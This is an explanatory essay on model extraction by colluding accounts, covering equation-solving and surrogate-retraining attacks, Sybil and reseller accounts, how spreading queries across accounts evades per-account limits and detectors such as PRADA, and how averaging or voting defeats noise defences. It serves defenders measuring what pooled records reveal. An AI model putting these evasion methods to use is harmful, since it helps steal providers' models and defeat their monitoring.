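# Measuring what colluding accounts learn when they pool queries to extract a model

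## Background: copying a model through its answers, alone or in a group

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. Whoever builds the copy never sees the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) or its training data, and needs only a customer's ability to send inputs and read outputs. Several customers can pool their answers to train one copy, because an answer is equally useful for training no matter which customer received it. A provider that checks each customer separately may then notice nothing unusual, even after the group has collected enough answers for a good copy.

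### What a prediction service gives away

A prediction service is a model that its owner keeps on a server and lets others use, usually for a fee. A customer sends a single input, called a query (figures about a loan applicant, a photograph, a question in plain English), and the service returns an answer. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that Amazon then charged $0.0001 per prediction and Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand.

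Answers differ in how much they reveal. Some services return only a label, such as "spam". Others add scores for the few most likely classes, or return a probability for every class. A language model returns text, which may also include the reasoning that precedes its final answer. Copiers want that reasoning as training material. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI developer Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct the reasoning traces of Anthropic's Claude models.

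Much of the later work on extraction starts from Tramèr and colleagues, who showed how cheap copying becomes when a service returns probabilities. Their simplest case is logistic regression, a model that gives each of $d$ input features a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+\beta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ make up $d+1$ unknowns. Applying the inverse sigmoid to the probability returned for a known input gives a linear equation in them, $w\cdot x+\beta=\sigma^{-1}(f(x))$. So $d+1$ queries are enough to recover every unknown if their equations are linearly independent, however many records the owner trained on. On the two-class models tested, extraction took 41 queries on average and at most 113, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform.

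Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no and multiple-choice splits, require a different attack. Each end point, or leaf, returns its own confidence value, which identifies it. The attacker changes one feature at a time and notes when the confidence value changes, which reveals the splits one by one. On the BigML service, the team copied a credit-risk tree exactly with 1,150 queries. The team had trained the target models in its own accounts.

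If the service withholds the probabilities, these methods fail and the attacker has to retrain, which means sending inputs, collecting the labels, and training their own model, the surrogate, on the pairs. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with random inputs and with inputs close to the decision boundary, the line in input space where the original's answer changes class. For two-class linear models, the best method of choosing inputs produced a surrogate that matched the original on over 99% of tested inputs after 827 queries on average. Models with more classes took about 26,000 queries to pass 99.9%, roughly a hundred times as many as with probabilities. Small neural networks took about 108,000 to reach 99%, and choosing their inputs carefully gave little advantage over picking them at random.

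Retraining is also the method that extends to large models. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop in which the attacker queries a few seed inputs, trains a surrogate on the answers, uses the surrogate to construct new inputs that should be informative, queries those, and trains again, repeating until the budget runs out. In the paper's experiments, labels alone were enough to train an accurate surrogate. Probabilities helped mostly when the attacker wanted to use the surrogate to make inputs that fool the original model.

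Copying a language model means training on the text of its answers instead of on labels. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It is not improper in itself, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation is distillation without authorisation, usually at large scale.

### How close is the copy?

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the original. The number depends on which inputs one tests. Tramèr and colleagues used two sets: a test set $T$ of realistic inputs, which the owner held back from training, and a set $U$ of inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. Write $f$ for the original and $\hat f$ for the surrogate, and let $I$ equal 1 where the two disagree and 0 where they agree. Then

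$$1-R_{\text{test}}=1-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T} I\big(\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big)$$

$$1-R_{\text{unif}}=1-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U} I\big(\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big)$$

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) adopted both measures when they built the first monitor for colluding users, described in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*.

A surrogate's agreement with the original can differ between realistic inputs and inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, because realistic inputs are a tiny part of that space. An image with a random value for every pixel is static, which no customer would send. A surrogate can agree with the original on every photograph and disagree on much of the static. In the 2016 experiments, a small neural network copied with 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.17% of realistic inputs and 94.32% of evenly drawn ones. Tramèr and colleagues noticed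 the same pattern in simpler models and suggested that realistic inputs tend to lie far from the decision boundaries, so a slightly misplaced boundary doesn't change the predictions for them.

The gap can also be larger and in the opposite direction. One of their copies of a public spam-filter tree matched the original on all the uniformly drawn inputs but on only 87.20% of the realistic ones, so $1-R_{\text{unif}}$ alone would have made it look perfect. The tree had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct fingerprints, so the attack could miss splits between leaves with the same fingerprint. Most likely, the missed leaves covered almost none of the input space but received a good share of actual e-mail.

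A copier who wants to stop paying for predictions cares about $1-R_{\text{test}}$, while one who plans to attack the original model with unusual inputs cares more about agreement on those inputs. For language models, sampling uniformly from all possible strings would produce mostly gibberish, so only $1-R_{\text{test}}$ has an obvious counterpart.

Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. A surrogate with high fidelity reproduces the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers on machine-learning systems can help one another, reports both figures for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The original was right 87.4% of the time. A surrogate trained on 25,000 of its answers was right 85.9% of the time and agreed with the original on 89.6% of test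 images. With 2,500 answers, agreement was 78.5%.

All these figures come from experimenters who had both the original model and the copy. A provider has only the original, but it can run a monitor, a program that reads the queries and answers and estimates what the users have learned. Kesarwani and colleagues express this estimate as a percentage and call it the extraction status.

### Accounts and the people behind them

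An account is one identity known to the service, such as a login, a paid key, or sometimes just a network address. The actor is whoever ends up with the answers. A whole office may share one login, and a single operator can hold thousands of accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) worked from public chat logs and had to treat each scrambled network address as an account, even though this merges people who share a connection.

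A colluding group is a set of accounts whose holders share the answers they receive, whether or not one operator runs them all. The group's pooled record contains all its members' queries and answers. A surrogate trained on the pooled record has at least as much information to learn from as one trained on any single member's share. A provider would like to assess the pooled record.

In the simplest case, one operator opens many accounts and presents them as unrelated. Security researchers call these Sybil accounts. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to campaigns by three AI companies. A single operator can divide the questions among its accounts to avoid paying for the same question twice.

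Independent customers can also share the answers they get. Each account has a real name and payment card, so it would pass an identity check. According to Duddu and colleagues, attackers could do this to split the cost of queries they would otherwise each pay for, or to sell query data on a marketplace. They draw an analogy with criminal markets, where one party steals data and another buys it for identity theft. This makes the arrangement plausible, but it is much less well documented than the mass opening of false accounts.

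A reseller buys access to a model and passes its customers' requests through, so it can keep every question and answer. The customers may not know this, and may only want cheaper access or access from a country the provider does not serve. Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. It did not say whether the network kept those customers' answers for training, or what the customers knew. According to Khilar, a second Anthropic report from 2026 covers campaigns that relayed real users' requests. A pooled record built from relayed requests would consist of questions people actually ask, so the resulting surrogate should do better on realistic inputs than on evenly drawn ones.

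### Attackers with different aims

Duddu and colleagues use "collusion" in their own sense, to mean explicit coordination in which attackers carry out one attack and use its outcome to improve another. A reseller's unwitting customers would not be colluding by this definition, even though their answers go into the pooled record. The survey, published in June 2026, covers both attackers who tamper with a model's training data to make the finished model easier to exploit and attackers who coordinate only as users of a finished model.

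Every attack by users of a finished model yields some knowledge and works better with some prior knowledge. This knowledge may be suitable training data, an idea of how the original's training data were distributed, a working surrogate, or the original's architecture. The survey predicts that two attackers gain by working together when one's attack yields knowledge that the other's needs.

Its opening example is directly about copying. One person is searching for an adversarial example, an input altered very slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The search can take a great many queries, and a searcher who succeeds usually throws away the failed attempts. Somebody training a surrogate could use those attempts, because each is an input paired with the original model's answer, and the queries have already been paid for. The searcher can sell the attempts to that person, or the two can split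 the cost of the queries from the start.

This discarded material may be useful, because a search for an adversarial example probes the region around a decision boundary, and a surrogate has to reproduce that boundary. Juuti and colleagues point out that one established extraction method computes its synthetic queries exactly as a standard method computes adversarial examples. In the 2016 experiments, however, inputs near the boundary helped a good deal with linear models but hardly at all with neural networks. Duddu and colleagues took this pairing from earlier work and did not test it themselves.

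The survey did test five other pairings, and its predictions held, although one attack gained only a little and gained less when given too much borrowed data. In one of the five, the attacker starts from a finished copy of a face classifier and tries to tell whether the original's training data contained 45% or 55% of one sex. The guesses were right 70% of the time with practice models trained independently of the original, and 98 to 99% of the time with surrogates extracted from it. The survey describes its guideline as a heuristic based on correlations. The guideline suggests where to look for collusion but does not measure how much a group has learned.

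When accounts pool queries for one shared aim, by contrast, every member wants the surrogate and contributes the same kind of material, inputs with answers. No attack has to finish before another can begin. The survey's matching of needs and yields has no entry for extraction helping extraction, and it would be of little use there, since the open question is how much the next member's record adds to what the group already has. The adversarial-example case still belongs partly to both kinds. Its query–answer pairs go straight into the copier's pooled record, but they come from an account whose owner never meant to copy anything. A provider that looks only for accounts behaving like copiers would leave that account out of the group.

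### Why services watch one account at a time

Accounts that share answers can easily get around per-account limits. Suppose a service returns only labels and allows each account 1,000 queries a day. The 26,000 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed for their models with several classes would take one account 26 days, or 26 accounts one day. If the attacker can fix all the inputs in advance, as in the equation-solving attack, the accounts don't have to communicate until the end. In a retraining loop, they must combine their answers between rounds, which is not difficult when one operator runs them all.

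Alarms have the same weakness. PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distances between one client's successive queries and raises an alarm when they stop following the bell curve that ordinary use produces. In tests where each attack came from a single client, it caught every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm. Khilar notes that a capable attacker defeats such detectors by spreading the queries across accounts until each account looks like an ordinary user. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, ignores accounts and judges each query by its content alone, so splitting an attack over 100 identities gains the attacker nothing. But a filter of that kind doesn't keep the query history needed to measure how much a customer has learned.

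Services have nonetheless usually worked account by account, because they bill, rate-limit and suspend by account. Their records are already sorted that way, and an alarm can identify a specific account. Groups are harder to monitor because the provider doesn't know which accounts share answers, and the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable. Among 1,000 accounts, there are about 8 trillion different sets of five. Many groups that look coordinated are also harmless. Khilar gives the examples of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company whose scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. A provider that raised an alarm over every such group would often accuse paying customers who had done nothing wrong.

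## What pooling adds: when a group learns more than its members

If a service always returns the same answer to the same input, whoever asks, then $k$ accounts that send $q$ queries each and share the answers can learn exactly what one account can learn with $kq$ queries. For example, three accounts that pool the answers to 1,000 queries each hold the same information as one account that sends the same 3,000 queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) defines an extraction attack by its total number of queries, the error of the copy and the probability of success, and the definition doesn't include the number of accounts.

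In this plain case, the group gains only the ability to send more queries without reaching the per-account limits or setting off the alarms. Counting everyone's queries together would remove that advantage, but Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) warned in *BDPL* that it would cause many false alarms and cut off the service early. To do better, a provider has to work out how much a given set of records reveals in combination. Adding up the accounts' individual figures usually gives the wrong answer, which can be too high or too low.

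### Counting only what is new

Information theory has a formula for this. Let $M$ be the model, which the copier doesn't know, and let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the records of two accounts, meaning their queries and answers. The mutual information $I(M;T_1)$ is the average amount by which reading the first record reduces uncertainty about the model. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The chain rule then gives

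$$I(M;T_1,T_2)=I(M;T_1)+I(M;T_2\mid T_1)$$

Two records together reveal what the first reveals, plus whatever the second adds for someone who has already read the first. Each further account adds whatever its record reveals beyond all the earlier ones. The order in which the records are read doesn't affect the total.

If the last term is smaller than $I(M;T_2)$, what the second record reveals on its own, the records overlap and the group knows less than the sum of what its members know. If it is larger, the records complement each other and the group knows more than that sum.

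Overlap is the more common case. Imagine a model that divides its inputs into 1,000 regions, each equally likely to receive a random query, and gives each region a yes or a no that nobody could guess from the others. Each region visited for the first time is worth one bit. A repeat visit is worth nothing. After $m$ random queries, the expected share of regions visited is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{m}$$

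An account that sends 300 random queries therefore covers about 259 of the regions, or 26%. A second account also covers 259, but the first has already covered about 67 of these, so the second adds only 192. Three accounts cover 59% and five cover 78%. The fifth account adds less than 8 percentage points, although on its own it covers as many regions as the first. A provider that added the five accounts' separate figures would report that the group had learned 130% of the model.

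If the accounts know where the regions are, they can divide them up so that no region is queried twice. Three accounts then cover 900 regions, or 90%, which would take eight accounts querying at random. A copier rarely knows the regions at the start and has to infer them from the answers, so a real group would usually do better than random querying but worse than a perfect split.

Kesarwani and colleagues measured overlap on a real decision tree that ten accounts attacked at once. After 1,000 queries from each account, their monitor reported an extraction status of 28% for one account, 51% for three together and 69% for five. If each account had independently covered a random 28%, three would have reached 63% and five 81%. All ten ran the same tree-search attack, which probably made their queries more alike than random ones. The comparison with random coverage is rough because the monitor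 merges the boxes that the accounts' queries span instead of counting the regions they visited.

*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that does the same subtraction. For each new query, the monitor estimates how much the query and its answer share with the training data, then subtracts what they share with earlier queries. It uses correlation in place of the conditional term in the chain rule. For a group, this works only if the earlier queries include those of the other members. Otherwise the monitor counts the same information once for every account that obtains it.

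### Answers that are useless alone

The equation-solving attack on logistic regression is the clearest example of complementarity. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns. Three accounts each send seven queries to a service that returns the model's exact probabilities.

Each of the three accounts has seven equations for 21 unknowns, so infinitely many models fit them. Two accounts together have 14 equations, and infinitely many models still fit. When the third account adds its seven, only one model fits, and the group can compute every weight exactly. This requires all 21 equations to be linearly independent. If all three accounts send the same seven inputs, the group has only seven independent equations, the same number as each account alone.

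How much an account can work out alone also depends on which inputs it sends. Suppose the first account sends an input of all zeros, which reveals the constant, and then six inputs that each have a single feature set to 1. It can subtract the constant from each of those six answers to get six weights. The other two accounts send only single-feature inputs, so each of their answers is a weight plus the constant, and they can't separate the two on their own. If the accounts pool their answers, they can subtract the constant from these as well and get the other 14 weights.

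Whether this counts as more than the sum depends on what one is counting. The equations simply add up, seven and seven and seven. Bits of information about the whole model behave similarly: with fixed answers and queries chosen in advance, the sum of the members' information is a ceiling on what the group has. The reason is that the model then determines each record completely, so the information in a record is just how unpredictable it was beforehand, and two records can't be more unpredictable together than they are separately. The surplus appears when the copier wants something narrower than "the model", such as one particular weight $Z$. For typical inputs,

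$$I(Z;T_1,T_2,T_3)>I(Z;T_1)+I(Z;T_2)+I(Z;T_3)$$

because any single account's equations leave $Z$ free to take any value, while all three accounts' equations fix it.

An account that can't solve the equations can still predict labels by picking one of the models that fit its answers. Suppose inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and the copier always picks the smallest weights that fit. A geometric calculation then gives agreement with the original's yes-or-no label on about 70% of inputs for one account, about 80% for two and 100% for three. Random guessing would agree on 50%, so each account alone beats it by about 20 points and the three together beat it by 50, which is less than the 60 points their separate gains add up to. The same 21 answers therefore complement each other for recovering the weights but overlap for predicting labels, so anyone who claims that a group learned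 more than its members should specify which of these they measured.

Mutual information is an average over the answers an account might receive, and particular answers can combine better than the average. Suppose a one-feature model returns yes above a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One account learns that the threshold is above 0.5, worth one bit. Another learns that it is below 0.6, worth about 0.7 bits. Together they have narrowed it to a tenth of the range, worth 3.3 bits. A monitor uses the answers that accounts actually received, so it can encounter cases like this even where the average shows only overlap.

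### When the answers carry noise

Some providers consider adding random errors to their answers to make copies of their model worse. Pooling can undo this, depending on how the errors in the answers to different accounts are related.

Suppose that each answer is the true probability plus an error with variance $s^2$. If $k$ accounts send the same input and average the answers, and any two of their errors have correlation $c$, the variance of the average is

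$$s^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

If the accounts' errors are independent, $c=0$ and the variance falls to $s^2/k$, so a typical error of 0.10 shrinks to 0.02 with 25 accounts. If every account gets the same error, $c=1$ and averaging does not reduce it.

Yan and colleagues turned the independent case into an attack, and they explicitly allow the attacker to be a group of colluding users. The attacker takes the $n+1$ queries needed to solve for a model with $n$ features, sends each one $r$ times, averages the answers, and solves the equations as if there were no noise. To choose $r$, the attacker starts with two repeats, calculates a 95% confidence interval for each true answer, and keeps doubling $r$ until the intervals are short enough. On a spam filter with 46 features, 17 repeats (799 queries) produced a copy that agreed with the original on 69.90% of test messages, and 36 repeats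 produced one that agreed on 89.94%. A single account sending the same 47 inputs over and over is easy to spot, but 17 accounts can split the 799 queries so that none of them repeats an input.

For a service that returns only labels, the counterpart of averaging is a majority vote. If a two-class service gives the wrong label 40% of the time, the majority of 25 independent answers is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this defeats any noise that leaves each answer right more than half the time by some fixed margin. If the attack needs $q$ queries without noise, $\rho$ is the highest error rate and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, voting multiplies the number of queries by

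$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

The formula overestimates how many repeats are needed. For an attack of 900 queries with 40% errors and $\delta=0.05$, it gives nearly 2,000 repeats of each query, but algorithms designed for noisy labels need far fewer. In the team's experiments on a linear model with 64 features, extraction took 900 queries without noise and 36,546 when the service flipped 40% of labels. At Amazon's prices, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65. Forty accounts could split the noisy extraction at about 914 queries each, slightly more than the 900 that one account needs without noise.

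Repeating a query doesn't help when the noise stays fixed for each input. BDPL, the defence that Zheng and colleagues designed, flips labels at random for inputs near the decision boundary and stores each flipped answer. Anyone who sends the same input again gets the stored answer, so a thousand accounts would all get the same wrong label. Yan and colleagues report that repetition defeats BDPL, but that should work only if the service doesn't store its answers. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) gives the same condition for a later attack on BDPL.

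The provider also has to share the store across accounts. If it fixes the noise separately for each account, one account that repeats an input always gets the same noisy answer, while $k$ accounts get $k$ independent answers and can average them. The rule about $k$ accounts and $kq$ queries then no longer holds, because the group can learn something that no single account could learn with the same number of queries. A provider that tested this defence with only one attacking account would not detect this weakness.

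Sharing the store doesn't fully solve the problem, because the group can avoid exact repeats. *QUEEN* (2024) describes an attack in which the copier sends several slightly altered versions of one image and averages the results. The service treats these as different inputs and adds separate noise to each, but the true answers are nearly identical. Training a surrogate also averages out some of the noise, because errors on neighbouring inputs are independent and a surrogate with a smooth boundary can't follow all of them. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) plots results for BDPL in which the copier's utility, a score for the copied model, rises from about 62% with 1,000 queries towards 80% with 20,000. Twenty accounts with 1,000 different queries each can therefore build a much better copy than one account can, although some of that improvement would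 happen without noise too.

Fixed noise harms honest customers, who get the same wrong answers and can't average them away either. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), which studies services that explain their predictions, tested noise that stays the same across queries, so that the explanations seem to come from another model. Enough of this noise could prevent extraction, but it reduced the explanations' usefulness more than it hindered the copier.

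### Asking at the same time, or one after another

So far, the timing of the accounts' queries has not mattered, but it matters when the copier chooses each query based on earlier answers. This case is studied in active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner picks which inputs get labelled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any active-learning algorithm that can make up its own inputs is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same error.

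Their simplest example is again the one-feature threshold. A binary search queries the middle of the remaining range, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats. It needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries to locate the threshold within a distance $\varepsilon$, while random inputs need roughly $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, that is ten queries instead of roughly a thousand. Under suitable assumptions, linear models with $d$ features show the same gap, needing roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries instead of $d/\varepsilon$.

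The ten queries have to come one after another. A group can shorten the wait by asking several questions at once. If $k$ accounts each send one query per round and spread them evenly over the remaining range, a round cuts that range into $k+1$ parts and leaves only one. The search then takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log(k+1)$ rounds:

| Accounts asking at once | Rounds | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|
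| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The group finishes in fewer rounds but uses more queries. The increase is small at first, since three accounts halve the number of rounds with five more queries. In the last row, the accounts send every query before seeing any answer, so they lose the advantage of active learning.

The table assumes that the members share every answer before the next round begins. If 31 accounts run the same binary search without sharing answers, they all send the same ten inputs, and the group uses 310 queries to learn what one account learns with ten. One operator running all 31 accounts can easily avoid this duplication, but customers who only trade their answers afterwards can't, so their pooled answers may reveal much less in an adaptive attack than the number of queries suggests.

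A related problem arises when a surrogate guides the search. To copy a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that can have a curved boundary, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random candidate inputs, queried the one closest to the current surrogate's boundary, retrained the surrogate, and repeated the process. On a dataset of mushrooms this took 1,001 queries, compared with 11,301 for the earlier method of Tramèr and colleagues, though the copy was less accurate (94.5% compared with 98.5%). Each round produces only one query, so ten accounts that follow the same surrogate and look at the same candidates all choose the same input. Querying the ten candidates closest to the boundary is better, but some of them may lie close together and have nearly the same answer, so a group would have to deliberately spread its queries along the boundary.

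Equation solving, by contrast, works just as well when the accounts query in parallel. The decision-tree attack of Tramèr and colleagues is adaptive, but a group could still explore different branches at once. One such attack on BigML took 4,013 queries and only about 35 minutes, so parallel accounts would mainly help a copier who faces a daily query limit.

Noise can even make adaptive querying work worse than random querying. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested an earlier defence for linear models that draws a slightly different model at random for every query. The label is almost always right far from the boundary, but wrong about half the time close to it, where active-learning algorithms send most of their queries. Voting therefore doesn't help there, and the adaptive attacks fail. A much cruder attack succeeds, in which the copier sends random inputs, multiplies each by its label (plus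 or minus one), and averages the products. The products cancel out in directions unrelated to the original's weights, so the average points roughly along the weights.

This attack took up to 10,000 queries to bring the error in the weights down to about 0.1, and around ten million to reach 0.001. It suits a group well because each account only has to keep a running total of its own products, and the members can add up their totals at the end without sharing answers during the attack. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, ten million queries would take one account 27 years, or 10,000 accounts one day. The queries would cost $1,000 at Amazon's price.

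All these results for adaptive querying concern fairly simple models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that for some kinds of model, active learning needs as many queries as random sampling, and that the effect of a single query is very hard to analyse for deep neural networks. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes that research on active learning reports smaller savings than the extraction literature does in comparable settings, and argues that extraction's reported success comes mostly from data the copier already had. If that is right, accounts copying a large model lose little by not coordinating their queries. A group of independent customers would also be more useful than its number of queries suggests, because each customer brings realistic inputs from their own work, which a lone copier may not be able to get.

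## Choosing what to measure: volume, coverage, fidelity or ability

Once a provider has assembled a group's pooled record, it can count the queries or work out how much of the input space they cover. It can also train a surrogate on the record and see how often the surrogate agrees with the original. Or it can train a student, meaning a model that learns from another model's outputs, and test what the student can do on real tasks. Counting takes seconds, while training and testing a student can take days. But the faster measures can give a badly wrong estimate of what a group has learned.

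### Counting queries and tokens

AI companies usually describe distillation campaigns by their volume. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, repeats Anthropic's count of over 16 million interactions by the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic later said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens after it introduced new safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) A provider can calculate such figures from its logs alone, but they measure only how much material left the service, not how useful it was.

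The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, states that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can also target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

Copying the same model can take very different numbers of queries. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Avital Shafran and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. A copier who already has 3,000 of the photographs can send only those. A copier with none can train a separate network to invent inputs on which the copy and the original disagree, but this takes 20 million queries. The two copies may differ in accuracy, but a provider that scored accounts by volume would score the copier without photographs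 more than 6,000 times higher.

At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per thousand queries, the 3,000 queries would cost $1.50 and the 20 million would cost $10,000. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling the whole dataset by hand costs at most about $2,400, which is less than the price of the 20 million queries. They treat the photographs as practically free because anyone can collect them from the internet.

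Volume also doesn't measure how much another model can learn from the answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to alter a language model's worked solutions so that other models learn less from them, while the original still solves just as many problems. In an example from a talk on the paper, the original's accuracy is 80%, and altering its solutions reduced the accuracy of a student model trained on them from 62% to about 45%.

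### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the model's input space, or of its internal feature space, that a set of queries has explored. To compute it, the provider needs the queries and a way to divide up the space, but doesn't have to train anything. The extraction status that Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor reported for groups of accounts was a coverage measure, so unlike a query count, it accounted for overlap between queries.

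But some parts of the input space matter far more than others. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that divides a plane along the line $y=\alpha x$. Realistic inputs have $x$ between 20 and 80, and the answers outside that range don't matter. If the line is straight everywhere, a copier can find $\alpha$ from two points, even if both lie outside the realistic range, and so learn the whole model after exploring almost none of the space.

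Suppose the boundary follows a different line on each side of the realistic range. The copier then has five parameters to find instead of one, and needs at least six points if they don't know which range matters. With two extra lines on each side, the copier has nine parameters to find and needs at least ten points. A copier who explored only the outer parts would cover 40% of the range and learn nothing about the part that customers use.

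The team estimated how often random inputs to real classifiers fall in the part of the input space that matters. A random image has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the photograph classifier's training data, so twenty million random images would include about two useful ones. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the chance was 0.01%. A provider that computes coverage should weight each part of the space by how often real customers use it. Otherwise, a group that sends random images may appear to know more than a group that sends photographs.

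### A surrogate trained by the provider

The provider can also train a surrogate on the pooled record, as the copier would, and measure how closely it matches the original. This requires a starting model, computing power and a set of realistic test inputs. The provider can easily get the original's answers to those inputs because it owns the model. Most of the computing goes into repeated training, since every group needs its own surrogate and the provider has to train again as the record grows. This is easy with a small classifier, but with a large language model it would be practical for only a few suspicious groups.

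Write $F(m,s,T)$ for the fidelity that a training method $m$ reaches with the record $T$, starting from $s$, the data and models that the copier already has. The provider tries one method, $m_0$, so

$$F(m_0,s,T)\le\max_m F(m,s,T)$$

The right-hand side is the best result that any copier with the same starting point could achieve. The provider's surrogate gives a lower bound on it. A surrogate that reaches 80% shows that the record is good enough for 80%, but if the surrogate reaches only 30%, a more skilled copier might still reach 80%. Trying several methods and keeping the best result can raise the bound, though the provider should test the winner again on fresh inputs, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

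The surrogate's score is a floor on what the copier could build only if the copier starts with at least as much as the provider assumed. A provider that starts from its own unreleased base model may build a better surrogate than an outsider could. The accounts must also share their answers. If the provider mistakenly includes an unrelated customer's queries, the surrogate may score higher than anything the real group could build. Leaving out a real member is safer because the floor is still valid, though lower than it could have been.

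Recent research suggests that copiers could do much better than a provider's simple attempt. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models a student that gives more weight to the most valuable examples. A provider that treats all examples alike would get less from the same record. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) criticises the habit of testing students immediately after distillation. A copier can continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Some defences that seemed effective at first failed after this further training.

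Better training methods may also require more access to the original model. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) recommends a method in which the teacher (the model the student learns from) grades the student's own attempts. A copier who has only a record of the teacher's past answers can't get those grades unless another model does the grading.

### Ability on real tasks

Fidelity is harder to define for language models because two correct answers may share few words. The provider could compare only the final answers to questions with a single solution, such as mathematics problems, but a copier may want much more than those answers. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions without its reasoning. The students reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher. Comparing the reasoning texts would probably have revealed little sign of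 copying.

Ability is the share of real tasks that a student completes. To measure what the record adds to it, the provider needs a student similar to the copier's, an identical student not trained on the record, and a set of tasks with reliable scoring. Kopiczko and colleagues used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and students from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Training on a larger Qwen model's actions raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the larger model's reasoning raised it to 35%. If a group's record contained such summaries and the provider trained its student only on the actions, the provider would miss nearly half of the ability that the record could support.

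A test of ability measures only the skills it includes. If a group has collected answers about chemistry, a student model trained on them may show no improvement at programming. The provider therefore has to look at what the group asked before choosing the test's tasks.

| Quantity | What the provider needs | Cost | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Logs | Almost none | How much material left the service | Whether the material was new or useful |
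| Coverage | Queries and a way to divide up the space | Low | How far the accounts overlap | Whether the explored parts matter |
| Fidelity of the provider's surrogate | Pooled record, starting model, test inputs | A training run for each group | A level of copying that the record permits | How much a better copier could get |
| Ability of a student | Pooled record, a student like the copier's, an identical untrained student, scored tasks | Usually the highest | What the record adds to useful skills | Skills outside the test |

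### What the copier already had

A model can score high on any of these tests without having learned from the queries. Suppose the original classifies 95.5% of a set of photographs correctly, and a competitor's classifier, trained without sending any queries, gets 92% right. Both must be right on at least 87.5% of the photographs, so they agree on at least that many. A provider that treated 88% fidelity as proof of theft could be accusing a competitor that copied nothing. The same caution applies to text. IBTimes UK notes that similar outputs alone don't establish that one company trained on another's answers.

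The knowledge gained is the difference between two copiers who are identical except that one has the record. If $A(s,T)$ is the ability reached from starting point $s$ with record $T$, and $A(s)$ is the ability reached without it, then the gain is

$$G=A(s,T)-A(s)$$

The larger student in the AppWorld experiment, Qwen3-32B, scored 12% before training on the teacher's actions and 25% after, so it could reach nearly half of its final score without that training.

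The copier without the record might still obtain similar training material elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues tested this for classifiers. Their simplest copier had a random part of the original's training data, sent the original only those inputs, and trained on its answers. The copy of the photograph classifier was right 79.21% of the time with 10% of the data and 92.09% with 50%, compared with 95.54% for the original. For the sentence task, the copies were right 77.85% and 81.94% of the time, compared with 83.64% for the original.

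The team then replaced the original's answers with the true labels from the dataset. The copies were almost equally accurate whether they trained on full probabilities, on the original's labels alone or on the true labels. They didn't learn noticeably faster from the original's answers either. The paper calls the original a "labeling oracle", because it only gives the copier labels that could be obtained elsewhere. Amazon charged four cents per label, so using the original to label 3,000 photographs saves about $120.

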